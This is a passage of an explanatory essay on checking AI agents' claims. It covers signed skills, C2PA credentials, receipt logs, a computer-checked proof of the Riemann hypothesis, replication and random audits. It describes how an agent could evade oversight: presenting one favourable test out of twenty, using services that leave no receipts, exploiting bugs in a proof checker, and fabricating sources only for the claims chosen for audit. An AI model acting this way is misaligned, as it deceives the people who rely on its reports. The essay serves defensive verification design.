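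Signatures might therefore protect agent skills less than one would hope. *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, from the software security organisation OWASP, reports that publishing a skill on the marketplace ClawHub once required only an instruction file and a week-old GitHub account, with no signature. OWASP recommends a signature that covers every file in a skill, a public log of updates, and a way to revoke keys. These measures would expose tampering after publication, but someone who took over a trusted publisher's account and key could still sign a malicious update.

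Figuera's protocol limits the damage from a stolen key by relying on the log's clock. A thief can write any date inside a receipt but cannot change when the log received it. The owner rejects every receipt logged after the service revoked the key, but forged receipts logged earlier still pass.

Even a signer that keeps its key safe can sign something false. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a standard for *Content Credentials*, which are signed records of the origin and editing history of an image, video or other file. Nikon added them to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack disguised an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner as a Nikon raw image file and loaded it through the camera's multiple-exposure mode. The camera then signed the picture as its own photograph.

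Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates behind its signatures, but the common validation tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, so they kept accepting the pug picture. When Horshack forced them to check, the picture failed. According to C2PA's security guidance, the standard allows a program to save a certificate's status when it signs a file, so that nobody has to look it up later. That saved status cannot reflect a flaw discovered afterwards.

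### Missing records

Missing records can also mislead. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove credentials from a file, and social media platforms have routinely done so. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with credentials to eight platforms. According to the AI Incident Database, all eight removed the credentials, and only YouTube added a warning, which it placed in the clip's description.

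Labels on the platforms are unreliable too, so a picture without one could easily be synthetic. The publication Indicator made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them. In a later test of more than 200 images and videos, Indicator found some improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, but Instagram labelled only 15 of 105.

An agent can avoid leaving receipts by not using any service that issues them. The owner then sees an empty log and cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or did something elsewhere. The log's operator can also leave receipts out. If a log holds twenty matching receipts and returns only ten, each of the ten will still pass every check. Figuera suggests that owners could download the whole log, services could send each receipt to several logs, or logs could sign a statement that their answer is complete.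 Sello does not yet guarantee completeness.

An incomplete set of genuine records can support a false conclusion. Suppose an agent tests a useless treatment twenty times, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by accident. The chance that at least one test will show a benefit is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If one does, the agent can present the genuine record of that test and leave out the other nineteen.

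Basu's runtime would record all twenty tests because every tool call passes through it, but its operator could delete the receipts. An outside service is harder for the operator to influence, but it records only the calls that reach it. Using both kinds of receipt would be safer than using either alone, because if the operator deleted a receipt, the service's copy would have no match in the runtime's records.

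### The Riemann hypothesis

A proof that a computer can check needs none of these records. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, the developers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming four things.

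1. The statement is right. Mathlib contains its own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory have vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they were the same.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

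The fourth test used several checkers because any one of them might have a bug. Rerunning a faulty checker would repeat its mistake, like the prime test with a memory fault described earlier. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found a spate of bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, as AI models became very good at looking for them. Some worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, but Breitner had not seen an AI try this without being asked. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

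The checks were also quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads and that another checker took 28 minutes on 80. Compiling all 175,187 files took longer, but anyone who starts from the exported proof can skip that step.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used it for a separate set. Sutherland published the exported proof with its hashes and instructions, so anyone with about 100 GB of memory can repeat the check without Claude. This addresses the possible objection that one company's AI was checking its own proof.

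The theorem would hold even if Claude had given a false account of how it found the proof. Checking the proof doesn't require understanding the argument, and mathematicians knew the theorem was true before they could fully explain why. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the argument, written with AI help, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

### When the AI also writes the statement

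The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually clear case because the AI did not write the statement it had to prove. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a statement can be wrong. It gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

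A valid proof may also prove something other than the claim it accompanies, much as a cited source may not support the claim that cites it. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so this is not evidence of deception, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

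Long definitions make the mismatch harder to spot. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. When the Xena post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The author thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. That is reasonable, because a mistake in the definitions would probably make the theorem false and so unprovable, but a successful proof would not rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

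The check also applies only to the formal proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They find that the Lean proof does not follow the argument in the written paper. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often translations fail in practice.

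Their objection matters mainly to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or build on one of its steps. For someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, a valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough, even if the written argument contains a mistake.

### Calculations, experiments and history

Calculations come closest to proofs. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a system in which an agent must support each value in its answer with receipts and an operation from a fixed list, such as a sum or a ratio. A separate program can then repeat the operation on the recorded data. This shows that the value follows from the data but, in the paper's words, "not external truth". If an AI invents the results of a clinical trial and correctly calculates their average, a checker who reruns the code will get the same average. To expose the fabrication, the checker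 would have to get the raw data from the hospital that supposedly collected them.

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a program ran correctly without revealing its inner workings, but it does not solve this problem. Basu notes that such proofs take minutes per query and establish only that the model ran as described. A model that runs as described can still produce a false answer.

Repeating an experiment can test the claim itself, but with less certainty. Suppose the experiment reports an effect 80% of the time when the effect is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. If an independent laboratory repeats it and finds the effect, that result is 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it isn't (0.80/0.05), which raises a 50% probability to 94%. If the laboratory finds nothing, the probability falls from 50% to 17%. Either result is good evidence, but not conclusive. The laboratory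 would also need equipment, materials and time, which may cost as much as the original work.

Many claims do not allow even that. Nobody can rerun a conversation from 690 to learn whether the Companion Surraq told Zayd his story, or repeat the year 2022 to see how many loyalty points customers left unused. The evidence is records and memories, and people who were not there have to rely on whoever kept them. A proof is different because everything the checker needs is in the file. The lottery example from earlier falls in between. A witness's word can make it likely that ticket 1 won, but the organiser's sealed record of the draw would be better evidence if the witness could not have altered it.

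### Archives, authors and audits

A separately held archive provides useful evidence because its operator usually has no stake in the claim. Its copy establishes the wording and date of the version it received. A website can show different content to different visitors, so copies from two archives are better than one. Archives are easy to search, but a page's presence in one doesn't show that its content is true.

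A checker can write to the supposed author, who may know things that no archive records. In the earlier example, a short email to the historian Sarah Richardson could have exposed the false citation before publication. The checker has to find the author's address independently, because a fabricator who made the page could also answer emails sent to the address printed on it. This check is not always possible, since some authors will not reply and many are dead.

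The table compares these checks with the automatic ones. The times in the last three rows are rough estimates.

| Check | Time needed | What it covers | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt from the runtime | About 12 milliseconds per answer | Every tool call the runtime carries out | Forgery by the operator |
| Receipt from the service | Under 1 millisecond of computing per call | Services that sign receipts, which are very rare | Work done elsewhere |
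| Fetching a cited page again | 200–500 milliseconds | Pages that are still online | Manufactured pages |
| Computer-checked proof | 3–28 minutes for the Riemann hypothesis | Formal mathematics | A statement other than the intended one |
| Archive search | Minutes | Whatever the archive happened to save | False pages that existed early enough |
| Asking the author | Days | Living people who reply | An author who lies or forgets |
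| Deep audit | Hours or days per claim | A small sample | Most claims outside the sample |

Even fetching a page again misses some invented sources. In Basu's results, the system caught only 78.4% of invented web sources, its lowest rate for any type of falsehood. Basu attributes the low rate to blocked requests and pages that had changed.

In a deep audit, a person checks one claim as thoroughly as is practical by reading the source, looking for older copies, writing to the author, and repeating the calculation from raw data. No organisation could do this for every claim, so the auditor must pick claims at random. A random sample is good for estimating how common fabrication is, but it can easily miss rare cases. If 50 of 1,000 claims are fabricated, auditing 57 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only five are fabricated, the auditor would have to check 450 for the same chance.

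A smaller sample can still deter fabrication. With the heavy penalty in the earlier example, forgery stopped being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reached one in eleven. Auditing one claim in ten would therefore be enough, provided the audits always expose fabrications and the penalty falls on someone it would deter. It may not deter an AI model, but it would probably deter the company that runs the model. If the company would lose as little by starting again under a new name as the forger in that example, even auditing nine claims in ten would not quite be enough.

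Receipts and logs make these audits more effective. Before the auditor draws the sample, the AI should have to submit its answer, sources and records to a log that it cannot change. Otherwise it could wait to learn which claims the auditor had chosen and fabricate sources for only those.
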